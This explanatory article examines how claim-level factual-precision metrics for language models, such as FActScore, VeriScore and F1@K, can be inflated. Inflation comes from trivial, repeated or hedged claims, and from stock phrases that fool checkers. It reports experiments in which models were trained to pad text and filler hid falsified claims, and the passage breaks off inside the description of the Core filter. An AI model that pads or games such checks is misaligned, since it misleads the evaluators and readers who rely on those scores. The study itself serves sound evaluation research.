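# How trivial, generic and repeated statements inflate claim-level factual precision

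## How a text is scored by its claims

Factual precision measures how much of a long text is true. An evaluator splits the text into short claims, checks each one against a source of evidence such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. Researchers use it mainly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models write long answers that mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, and many later tools follow the same general method.

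The measure counts how many of a text's claims are correct, regardless of whether they tell the reader anything. A text can score well because its author was careful, but also because its claims are obvious, repetitive or too vague to be wrong, or because the text makes very few claims.

### From sentences to a percentage

Suppose someone asks a model for a biography of Ingrid Dahl, an invented musician, and the model writes:

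> Ingrid Dahl is a Norwegian cellist. She studied in Vienna and joined the Oslo Philharmonic in 1974. In 1983 she won the Nordic Strings Prize for her recording of Bach's cello suites.

The evaluator, usually another language model, first breaks each sentence into claims. A claim is a short statement carrying one piece of information; papers also call it an atomic fact or a subclaim. The evaluator then looks for evidence on each claim, labels the claim, and divides the number of supported claims by the total. Suppose Dahl's Wikipedia article confirms most of the biography, but gives 1976 as the year she joined the orchestra and doesn't mention Vienna.

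| Claim | Wikipedia article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl is Norwegian | confirms | supported |
| Dahl is a cellist | confirms | supported |
| Dahl studied in Vienna | silent | not supported |
| Dahl joined the Oslo Philharmonic | confirms | supported |
| Dahl joined the Oslo Philharmonic in 1974 | gives 1976 | not supported |
| Dahl won the Nordic Strings Prize | confirms | supported |
| Dahl won the prize in 1983 | confirms | supported |
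| Dahl won the prize for her recording of Bach's cello suites | confirms | supported |

Six claims out of eight hold, so the factual precision is 75%.

The Vienna claim fails although nothing contradicts it, because FActScore counts a claim as supported only if a source confirms it. A claim the source doesn't mention scores the same as one it contradicts. To check how often this is unfair, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for evidence of 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about little-known people and found support for three.

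Scoring whole sentences would be simpler but coarser. For example, the second sentence about Dahl would fail even though she did join the orchestra. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

The same text can be split into claims in different ways, and this can change its score. Dahl's prize sentence yields three claims, and the last two both contain the first. If the splitter kept that sentence whole, it would find six claims in the biography, four of them supported, and the score would be 67% instead of 75%. The sample splits that Min and colleagues gave their splitting model also repeat claims. One sample sentence, about the astronaut Michael Collins, yields eight claims, and five of them are the same statement at increasing length, from "Collins became an astronaut" to a version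 with the group, NASA and the year. *DecMetrics* (2025) makes the general point that two splitters will produce different scores if they cut a text into different numbers of claims. Splitters seem to misreport a text only rarely. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated its answer, plus three that the splitter had missed.

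To automate the checking, Min and colleagues retrieve five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and give them to a language model, followed by the claim and the question "True or False?". For each of the three systems they studied by hand, the best variant of the automated checker came within two percentage points of the human score. The absolute numbers still depend heavily on the tool. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the procedure with openly available models and scored the same archived biographies. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, but the ten models they compared ranked in the same order as under the original ChatGPT-based checker. A FActScore therefore means little unless the tool is named, though comparisons within one tool are steadier.

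### FActScore's definition and its three assumptions

Let $y$ be an answer, $A_y$ the list of claims in it and $C$ the source of evidence. The score of one answer is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,],$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the source supports claim $a$ and 0 if it does not. The score of a model $M$ is the average over a set of prompts $x$, taking only those that the model answers:

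$$\text{FActScore}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,f(M_x)\mid M_x \text{ responds}\,\big].$$

Min and colleagues state three assumptions: it is beyond debate whether the source supports a claim, every claim in the answer has equal weight, and pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

The first holds reasonably well for biographies. Two people labelling the same answer agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which system had written it, and most disagreements were over debatable claims. One was over whether Gerhard Fischer, who patented a metal detector that someone else had invented decades earlier, is an inventor.

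The equal weighting of claims matters most here. Dahl's nationality counts as much as the prize that made her famous, and an unnecessary claim counts as much as either. The third assumption covers only the source, so the definition allows the text's own claims to overlap. Each answer also counts equally in the average, however many claims it contains, so a model is not penalized for making two claims where another makes sixty.

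The condition "responds" removes declined answers from the average. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the effect with results on short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong; the older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. When declined questions are left out, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 46% and o4-mini 24%, although o4-mini gave slightly more right answers. That may well be the better ranking. OpenAI argues there that errors are worse than abstentions, and a reader who acts on wrong answers would probably agree. But the 46% alone doesn't show that the model left about half the questions unanswered.

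### The 2023 evaluation by hand

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, evenly across nationalities and levels of fame, and asked three commercial systems for a biography of each. The systems were ChatGPT, InstructGPT (an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions) and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. Software split each answer into claims, and freelancers corrected the split. Others then labelled each claim against English Wikipedia as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. The annotation cost about $4 per answer.

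| System | Claims per answer | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

The last column is calculated from the others. ChatGPT's 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the percentage of requests it answered. Irrelevant claims therefore stay in the denominator and lower the model's score. If they were excluded, PerplexityAI, which often copied off-topic search results, would have scored about 85%.

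ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems were also less accurate towards the end of an answer than at its start, so a model that stops early keeps the claims most likely to be correct. Min and colleagues suggest that facts given early, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

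FActScore measures precision and not recall (how much of what belongs in the answer is there), and the paper warns that a model which declines too often, or states fewer facts, may score higher without being better. Its example is a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate in what it covers but leaves out how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. The paper recommends publishing the score together with the share of declined answers and the average number of claims. The score alone does not show a large difference between Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models of the time. In the paper's automated comparison of newer models, they scored about the same at equal size, but Vicuna's answers contained about 51 claims and Alpaca's 17.

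These scores are now out of date, but the procedure is still in use, with stronger models in both roles. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 listed the relevant claims in each answer and checked them in batches of ten while browsing the web. On FActScore's biography prompts, with browsing allowed, OpenAI reported that 5.7% of o3's claims and 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's were wrong. Models still have plenty of room to improve on harder material. In September 2026, the best model in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), gpt-6.1-sol, reached a factual precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.45 when working out the conclusions of medical reviews.

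Some reporting has moved in the direction Min and colleagues asked for. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI published both the share of incorrect claims and the number of correct claims per answer. The share of incorrect claims fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, while the number of correct claims per answer fell from 7.7 to 7.2. Without both numbers, readers could not see that the gain in accuracy was far larger than the loss of detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports how often an answer contains any error, in conversations that users had flagged. Adding true claims cannot improve that figure, though shortening the answer still can.

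### Ways to score well without telling the reader more

Padding means adding claims that are very likely true but tell the reader little or nothing new. The crudest kind is the trivial claim, which is true of almost anything of its sort, such as "Ingrid Dahl is a person." In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden that just repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They built a filter, Core, to remove such claims before the count.

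A generic claim is a true statement about the wider subject that does not help answer the question, such as "The cello has four strings." In the 2023 evaluation, a human labeller could have marked it irrelevant, which would have lowered the score. The automated checker labels claims only true or false, so a generic claim that it accepts counts in the model's favour. Some later tools try to prevent this. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search, first discards irrelevant ones. This check should remove the sentence about strings, but it may well keep "Ingrid Dahl is a person" because that claim is about Dahl. *ElementCheck* (2026) says that VeriScore extracts only claims that a checker could verify, but trivial claims are among the easiest to verify.

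Repeating a fact can add supported claims without adding information. After "Dahl is a cellist", the sentence "Dahl plays the cello professionally" counts as a second supported claim. Claims that follow from an earlier one have the same effect, so "Dahl is a musician" would also add a supported claim, because it must be true if she is a cellist. The nested claims in FActScore's sample splits show that a splitter can produce such duplicates from an ordinary sentence, even when no one is trying to inflate the score.

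A writer can also raise the score by weakening a risky claim instead of adding safe ones. If the biography had "Dahl joined the Oslo Philharmonic in the 1970s" in place of the wrong year, the claim would pass and the score would rise from 75% to 87.5%, although the text would be less specific. A hedge such as "Dahl may have studied in Vienna" weakens a claim further, and whether it passes depends on how the checker treats "may have". Weakening a claim can be legitimate, because someone who does not know the year ought to give the decade. Vague claims can also fail. One PerplexityAI answer credited the actor Kang Ji-hwan with donations to "various charities and organizations", and the claim failed because his Wikipedia page did not mention them.

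The last way to raise the score is to say less. If Dahl's biography ended after "Ingrid Dahl is a Norwegian cellist", it would score 100%, with two supported claims out of two. F1@K, a later score that combines precision with a count of supported claims, penalises an answer this short.

### Preference training, reinforcement learning and reward hacking

A weakness in a measure does more damage once developers train models to score well on it, because training can lead models to exploit flaws that nobody had looked for.

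In preference training, a judge picks the better of two answers to the same request. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the training then makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, sometimes through a reward model, a second model that learns to turn such rankings into a number. The judges were people at first, but an automatic score can rank the answers just as well.

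In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as the last of three steps in the method the book is named after. The first two are basic training to follow requests and collecting human preferences for a reward model. The reward can also come from checking the answer directly, without a reward model.

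Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways its designers did not intend. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) traces it to rewards that only approximate the real goal. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a boat in a racing game that keeps crashing into a wall to collect points and never finishes its laps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the same problem in preference training, where a model may learn to produce answers that the reward model or human judges rate highly instead of doing the task. When factual precision is the reward and answers full of easy claims score higher, training makes such answers more common, even if the model has no intent to cheat.

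## The arithmetic of adding easy true claims

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected factual precision whenever the new claim is more likely to pass the check than the answer's average claim, as trivial claims nearly always are. Two common corrections, a penalty on short answers and the F1@K score, remove the reward for saying very little, but they can reward filler more than precision alone does.

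### Precision and the next claim

Take an answer with $N$ claims, of which $S$ pass the check, so that its precision is $P=S/N$. The writer considers adding one more claim, which has probability $q$ of passing. The expected change in precision is

$$\frac{S+q}{N+1}-\frac{S}{N}=\frac{q-P}{N+1}.$$

The change is positive exactly when $q$ exceeds $P$. Ingrid Dahl's biography had six supported claims out of eight. Adding "Dahl is a person", which is certain to pass, raises the score from 75% to 77.8%. Adding instead an interesting detail that the writer is only 70% sure of lowers the expected score to 74.4%.

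The rule still holds if the writer doesn't know which of the existing claims are right. $S$ is then an expected number, and expected numbers add up claim by claim, even when the claims depend on one another. If a claim has a 90% chance of passing, a paraphrase of it has about the same chance, so it adds as much to the expected score as a new fact the writer is equally sure of. The score varies more with the paraphrase, because an error in the original claim would count twice.

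Strictly, $q$ is the chance that the checker accepts the claim, which can differ from the chance that the claim is true. For *VERISCORE*, the paper on the scoring tool VeriScore, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) asked people to judge 320 claims from model answers against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. In a separate look at 80 claims with automatic verdicts, the researchers found that the accepted ones read like encyclopedia entries. Claims that tied several facts together often failed because no search result covered the connection. One rejected claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. A plain filler sentence is therefore more likely to be accepted than a complicated true one, even when the writer is equally sure of both.

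Now suppose the writer adds $m$ claims that are certain to pass. The errors stay where they are and the text grows around them. To reach a target precision $t$, the writer needs

$$\frac{S+m}{N+m}\ge t,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m\ge\frac{tN-S}{1-t}.$$

If 15 of a text's 30 claims are supported, its precision is 50%. Reaching 80% takes $(24-15)/0.2=45$ added trivial truths, for 60 supported claims out of 75. Reaching 90% takes 120 and reaching 95% takes 270, since halving the share of errors means doubling the total number of claims. Padding can't raise precision to 100% because the 15 unsupported claims remain in the text.

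Forty-five claims would take about ten sentences, at the 4.4 claims per sentence that Min and colleagues counted in ChatGPT's biographies. A language model can produce ten dull sentences very easily. The writer could instead reach 80% by correcting nine of the errors, or exceed it by deleting twelve of them. Unlike padding, both require knowing which claims are wrong.

### Why precision also favours a single claim

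A writer who is free to choose the length can raise expected precision even further by cutting claims. An answer's expected precision is the average probability that its claims are true. If the writer adds claims in order from most to least certain, this average never rises, so the safest claim on its own scores highest. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with 50 facts and no mistakes, but is far easier for a model to produce.

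An answer's factual precision can be raised by removing risky claims or by adding easy true ones. Padding is less conspicuous when the reader expects length, because a one-line answer to a request for a full biography looks like a failure.

### FActScore's penalty on short answers

The published definition of FActScore has no term for length, but the program that Min (2023) released with the paper does. By default it multiplies the precision of each answer by

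$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N>10,\\[2pt] e^{\,1-10/N} & \text{if } N\le 10.\end{cases}$$

The penalty factor is 0.0001 for an answer with one claim, 0.37 for five claims, 0.78 for eight and exactly 1 for ten. Users can change the threshold, or set it to 0 to turn the penalty off, and the program also reports the score without the penalty. Min estimates that ten claims take roughly two sentences, so the penalty usually doesn't change the ranking of systems unless one of them always gives very short answers.

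Under the penalty, a response that makes only the single safest claim scores close to zero, but one that makes ten trivial claims avoids the penalty completely and scores 100%. Jiang and colleagues' example, "Biden is a human" written ten times, has just enough claims to avoid it. The program does not discount repeats. When a sentence recurs word for word, the program reuses the claims it extracted the first time and counts them again.

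For answers just under the threshold, the penalty makes padding more attractive than before. Dahl's biography has eight claims, so its 75% shrinks to 58%. Two trivial additions bring it to eight supported claims out of ten with no penalty, a score of 80%. Two false additions would help as well, because the factor depends on the number of claims and not on how many are right. An extra false claim multiplies the score by

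$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,e^{\,10/(N(N+1))},$$

which is greater than 1 for every $N$ from one to nine. Two inventions would lift Dahl's score from 58.4% to 60%. The effect is small at eight claims and enormous at two or three, although few serious comparisons involve answers that short.

### F1@K

F1@K gives credit for detail directly. It first appeared with SAFE, and Song and colleagues adopted it for VeriScore. It combines precision with a stand-in for recall, which counts supported claims up to a target $K$:

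$$R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

with a score of 0 if no claim passes. (The formula printed for $S$ in the VeriScore paper also divides by the number of claims. This must be a slip, since the text calls $S$ a count.) A model's VeriScore is the average of F1@K over its answers.

Song and colleagues set $K$ for each kind of question to the median number of claims that their extractor found in the answers of all the models tested. $K$ was 32 for LongFact (questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics), 26 for biographies, 11 for prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations and 4 for FreshQA, whose questions mostly need short answers.

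While $S$ is below $K$, the formula simplifies. Substituting $P=S/N$ and $R_K=S/K$ gives

$$F_1@K=\frac{2\,(S/N)(S/K)}{S/N+S/K}=\frac{2S}{N+K}.$$

Each additional true claim adds 2 to the numerator of $2S/(N+K)$ and only 1 to the denominator. Since the fraction is less than 1 here, every true filler claim raises the score, even in an answer with no errors, where precision would stay the same.

The score also encourages guessing. A claim with probability $q$ of passing raises the expected score if

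$$\frac{2(S+q)}{N+K+1}>\frac{2S}{N+K},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{S}{N+K}=\frac{F_1@K}{2}.$$

Adding a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being supported exceeds half the current score. The answer with 15 of 30 claims supported and $K=60$ scores $30/90=0.33$, so a guess needs a better than one in six chance, compared with better than one in two under precision alone.

Adding the 45 trivial truths to that answer gives it 60 supported claims out of 75. Recall is then 1, precision is 0.8, and F1@K rises from 0.33 to 0.89. The table compares this with the writer's other options.

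| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision with FActScore's penalty | F1@K, with K = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Only the safest claim | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| All errors deleted | 15 of 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| All errors corrected | 30 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Original plus 45 trivial truths | 60 of 75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
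| Nothing but 60 trivial truths | 60 of 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F1@K removes the gain from brevity, since the score for giving only the single safest claim drops to 0.03. But it ranks the padded answer, which still has all 15 of its errors, above the answer with every error corrected, whereas precision ranks the two correctly.

How much padding raises the score depends on $K$. With VeriScore's value for biographies, 26, the corrected answer again scores higher than the padded one, 1.00 against 0.89. The first 11 trivial claims lift the original from 0.54 to 0.78, and the other 34 add only 0.11. Once $S$ reaches $K$, the score becomes $2S/(N+S)$. True filler still raises it as long as the answer contains an error, though more slowly, and a guess again raises the expected score only if its chance of being true is above roughly the answer's current precision. Padding therefore raises the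 score most in answers where $S$ is well below $K$.

Song and colleagues noted from their own results that the measure "favors longer outputs". On FreshQA, 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, against 72.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, but Haiku scored higher. GPT-4o averaged 3.4 claims per answer and Haiku 5.5, with $K$ set to 4. The researchers read the claims and found that GPT-4o's were to the point, while Haiku's included more side information. They also attribute the drop in score between two versions of GPT-3.5 to shorter answers. The June 2023 version wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 over six kinds of question, while the November version wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5.

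Some readers will want side information, but F1@K counts it the same way whether it is useful or padding. Song and colleagues considered making all the models write answers of similar length, but people don't use models that way, and a model forced to write more than it needs to may also make more mistakes.

### The choice of K

Several later groups have objected to $K$. Chen and colleagues call it a "semi-arbitrary constant". They doubt that the median answer indicates much about how many facts a good answer should contain, and report the raw number of supported claims instead. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but this is wrong at least for VeriScore as published, because its formula caps recall at 1.

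The median also depends on which models the evaluator tests. An answer with 20 claims, all supported, scores 1.00 if $K$ is 20. If the evaluator adds wordier models and $K$ rises to 40, the same answer scores 0.67. Padding by some models can thus lower the scores of others. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), which shares an author, Iyyer, with VeriScore, calls such rules "inherently brittle" because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants.

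$K$ is the same for every question in a set. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that this can overestimate coverage for simple questions and underestimate it for complex ones. Overestimation can happen when an answer to a simple question reaches $K$ with side facts but misses the one that mattered. But the more obvious errors seem to be the opposite. With $K$ at 21, an answer that gives all five facts a simple question needs gets a recall of 24%, while an answer with 21 facts gets full recall on a question that needs a hundred.

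Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, also object that a low recall does not tell a developer which facts are missing. This matters for padding too, because $K$ is only a number and any true claim counts toward it. Sixty true statements about cellos count as much as sixty about Dahl.

The case for $K$ is that a complete list of the facts expected in an open-ended text is hard to build. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses F1@K on the grounds that nobody can define one. *FactBench* (2024), which tests models on real user prompts, leaves out recall and gives film recommendations as an example of a request with no exhaustive list of relevant facts. Even Dejl and colleagues accept that a definite list is practically impossible, and measure coverage against a chosen collection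 of texts instead. Liu and colleagues drew up reference facts for 1,096 questions, but only after discarding questions with many acceptable answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

$K$ works on such questions and adds no expense, because the evaluator has already extracted the claims. The rest of the procedure is expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 GPT-4o answers before they trained smaller models to do the job. $K$ is probably worth using as a rough guard against very short answers, but it is a poor target for a writer who can produce filler. Where reference facts exist, measuring recall against them removes most of the credit for trivial claims.

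### Extractors that add their own filler

SAFE's extractor, which reuses FActScore's sentence-splitting instructions with little more than a short task description in front, also produces duplicates. When Song and colleagues compared it with their own extractor, its output included four claims about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. The last claim entails the others, so if it is true, one piece of information counts four times. If the checker rejects only the last claim, the group still scores 75%, whereas the statement would have scored 0 if it had been kept whole. SAFE also extracted the trivial claim "3.2 is a number".

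Such by-products can raise a score substantially. Suppose an extractor adds one trivial truth of this sort for each of the 30 claims in the earlier example. The answer then has 45 supported claims out of 60, and its precision rises from 50% to 75% although the text is unchanged.

VeriScore addresses this by extracting only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues define these as descriptions of a single event or state, with whatever details, such as time and place, are needed to identify it. The extracting model processes the answer one sentence at a time. Its input also includes the question, up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so that it can replace a pronoun such as "she" with a name. It is instructed to skip opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal stories, and to return nothing if a sentence has no verifiable content.

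Keeping an event's details in one claim reduces overlap. In the paper's example, Jensen Huang's founding of NVIDIA in 1993 in California is one claim, which passes only if every part does. An extractor strictly following this rule would find five claims in Dahl's biography instead of eight. The orchestra and the wrong year would form a single false claim, the prize would count once instead of three times, and the score would be 60% instead of 75%.

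Song and colleagues tested the extractor on 15 texts from each of eight sources, from Wikipedia articles to Reddit stories. Three raters compared the claims that each method had extracted. They preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgments, 19 of them marginally, and all three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts. The result is decisive, but it doesn't address padding, because the raters had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, not the more informative one.

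To save time and money, the comparison also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed "3.2 is a number". When Song and colleagues tested the check separately on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims. Of those removed, 42% were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or not claims, and the other 58% were relevant and should have stayed.

The rule about verifiable claims mainly keeps answers from losing points for content that nobody could check. One answer in the paper compares betacyanin, the red pigment in beetroot, to a superhero's cape, and SAFE turns the comparison into a claim that will probably fail. The rule does much less to prevent padding. The sample splits provided with VeriScore's instructions include a sentence on sweet potatoes, which yields separate claims that the roots are large, starchy, sweet-tasting, tuberous and used as a root vegetable.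 All five are verifiable, so a model could easily gain points by adding claims like these.

### The precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced both problems two decades earlier. BLEU, a measure that a group at IBM introduced in 2002, scores a translation by the share of its words and short word sequences that also occur in human translations. If BLEU simply counted matches, a program could score well by repeating a common word. For example, if the human translation is "the cellist joined the orchestra", the output "the the the the" would have perfect word precision, because each of its words occurs in the human translation.

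BLEU therefore clips each word's count at the largest number of times the word occurs in any single reference translation (Papineni, 2002). "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the output scores two out of four. The same limit applies to sequences of two, three and four words.

Clipping does not stop a program from translating only the words it is sure of, so BLEU also multiplies the result by a penalty for short output. In another 2002 paper, Papineni wrote that this penalty "prevents cheating". *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives it as $e^{1-r/c}$ when the output length $c$ is at most the reference length $r$. FActScore's factor has the same form, with the number of claims in place of $c$ and a fixed 10 in place of $r$.

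The weak point of the later version is its fixed number. A biography request doesn't come with a reference that shows how long the answer should be and how often each word should occur, as a translation does. FActScore has no counterpart to clipping. VeriScore treats an answer's claims as a set, which in principle excludes exact duplicates, but a paraphrase still counts as a new claim.

To address trivial matches, the American standards institute NIST adopted a variant of BLEU that gives more credit for word sequences that are harder to match. But FActScore, in 2023, gave every claim the same weight.

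## Texts written to raise the score, and a filter against them

A language model can learn from a few examples to write biographies that contain almost no information, and these can score far above its ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues showed this in the paper that introduced Core, a filter that discards trivial and repeated claims before the rest are counted. With Core, the near-empty biographies scored below ordinary ones in every comparison. There is much less evidence that Core makes the scores of ordinary texts more accurate.

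### Training models to write filler

Jiang and colleagues got ChatGPT to produce padding just by prompting it. Its biography of the French footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5%, but when they asked for something tautological about him, repeated in different words, the answer scored 100%.

That shows little about models under evaluation, because the evaluator chooses the prompt. A model that games the score has to pad in response to an ordinary request. To build such models, the researchers wrote two short texts about each of five people, one made of trivial claims and one that repeats a single fact. These sentences come from their examples:

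| Style | Sample sentences |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | "Toyoko Tokiwa has weight." "Adil Rami can move." "Song Kang won't live forever." |
| Repetitive | "Emmett Skilton was born in NZ." "Emmett Skilton's country of birth is New Zealand." "Emmett Skilton's birth certificate says New Zealand." |

They showed the examples to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and had it write five texts in each style about each of several other people. These people came from a new set of 1,024 with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over four levels of fame and four groups of regions. They then trained Mistral itself and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on these texts. The training prompt was FActScore's plain request for a biography, so the models learned to pad without being told to. The researchers kept 112 people aside for testing.

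On biographies, 54.0% of the claims in Mistral's normal texts passed FActScore's check. The uninformative version of Mistral reached 83.0% and the repetitive version 78.0%. GPT-2 nearly matched Mistral with uninformative text, at 82.2%, but reached only 35.4% with repetitive text.

GPT-2's two results differ, as Jiang and colleagues also suggest, because a model needs at least one true fact about its subject to gain from repetition, but none to gain from uninformative text. It can write that Emmett Skilton has a name without any information about him. If it writes that he is Canadian, twenty paraphrases of that statement add twenty unsupported claims. The pattern did not hold for texts about places, where GPT-2 scored 80.7% with repetition and 75.8% with uninformative text, perhaps because a place's name often reveals a fact about it.

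The uninformative texts scored below 100% even though nearly everything in them should be true, probably because Wikipedia articles rarely state obvious facts, such as that their subject can move.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with SAFE, which includes a relevance check. The check evidently failed to remove many trivial claims, because the scores of uninformative biographies still rose from 61.7% to 84.8%.

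Padding raised the score less where the normal text already scored well. Under FActScore, uninformative text raised the score from 81.5% to 88.7% on culture and entertainment, and from 79.9% to 86.7% on places. On medical questions, checked with SAFE, it raised the score only from 83.4% to 83.6%, though repetitive text scored 87.3%.

VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, scored uninformative texts about places lower than normal ones (67.4% against 78.7%). It did not penalise repetitive texts, which scored 78.9%. The paper describes this trend as similar to the FActScore results, but the two differ before filtering. VeriScore's extraction rules appear to give some protection against claims like "X exists".

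The paper gives no score for normal biographies by GPT-2, so its 82.2% can only be compared with Mistral's 54.0%. Since GPT-2 has less factual knowledge than Mistral, the true gain from padding was probably larger than this 28.2-point difference.

### Hiding false claims under filler

Padding can also make a less accurate text score higher than a more accurate one. To test this, Jiang and colleagues extracted the supported claims from Mistral's normal biographies. They had GPT-3.5 falsify each claim with a probability of one half, and GPT-4o merge the results into a coherent text. They then appended sentences from the models trained to pad.

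| Biographies | FActScore, uninformative filler | With Core | FActScore, repetitive filler | With Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 54.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Falsified text | 47.7% | 41.0% | 47.7% | 41.0% |
| 2 sentences added | 50.4% | 41.5% | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| 4 sentences added | 52.4% | 42.1% | 52.0% | 42.2% |
| 6 sentences added | 54.2% | 42.1% | 53.8% | 42.7% |
| 8 sentences added | 55.8% | 41.9% | 55.3% | 43.1% |
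| 10 sentences added | 57.0% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 43.0% |

Adding six uninformative sentences or eight repetitive ones raised the falsified biographies' scores just above those of the originals. With Core, the filler changed the score by about two points at most, and the falsified biographies still scored well below the originals.

Filler was much less effective on culture and entertainment than on biographies. Falsification lowered the entertainment score from 81.5% to 72.4%, and adding 40 uninformative sentences raised it only to 81.3%. It took 50 to exceed the original score, at 82.2%. This is because the effect of padding depends on how much likelier the filler is to pass than the rest of the text. Uninformative text on entertainment passed 88.7% of the time, only seven points above the originals, compared with 29 points on biographies.

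The falsified texts' scores are hard to interpret. If half of the supported claims became false and nothing else changed, the score should fall from 54% to 27% on biographies and from 81.5% to about 41% on entertainment. The actual scores were 47.7% and 72.4%. If the merged texts left out the originally unsupported claims, both scores should be near 50%, which fits the biographies but not the entertainment texts. The checker may have accepted many of the falsified claims, or GPT-3.5 may have changed fewer than intended. The experiment shows that filler can offset a drop of six to nine points, but not how many errors it masked.

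### Stock phrases that fool the checker

Appended text can also raise a score because the checker makes a mistake. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source document. They looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and from these picked the phrase "the document discusses". They appended this fragment to summaries unchanged, and also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

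On four of the six measures, these additions raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. All four rely on smaller models trained to compare texts. In an example the researchers chose for its large effect, MiniCheck's score for the statement that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when "The document discusses" was added after it. The phrases barely changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to judge the summaries directly.

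A better checker would solve this problem, because the phrases contain no facts and shouldn't affect the verdict. But it would not stop padding, because even a perfect checker would accept a true claim like "Ingrid Dahl is a person" every time. The score is inflated because that claim counts as much as the others.

Another of Ramprasad and Wallace's tests is closer to padding. They had a model add an irrelevant but accurate sentence from the source document to a summary that contained errors. Scores rose on most of the measures, in many cases by as much as when the errors were corrected. The prompted GPT-4o-mini's scores again stayed about the same.

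### How Core selects claims

Core runs after a tool extracts claims from a text and before it checks them. It selects some claims from the full list and passes only those on. An evaluator can therefore combine it with FActScore, SAFE or another tool without changing how that tool judges a claim.

The selection is a small optimisation problem. Let $x_i$ be 1 if Core keeps claim $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the claim's weight. Core solves

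$$\text{maximise }\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i x_i\le 0,$$

$$x_i+x_j\le 1\ \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse.}$$

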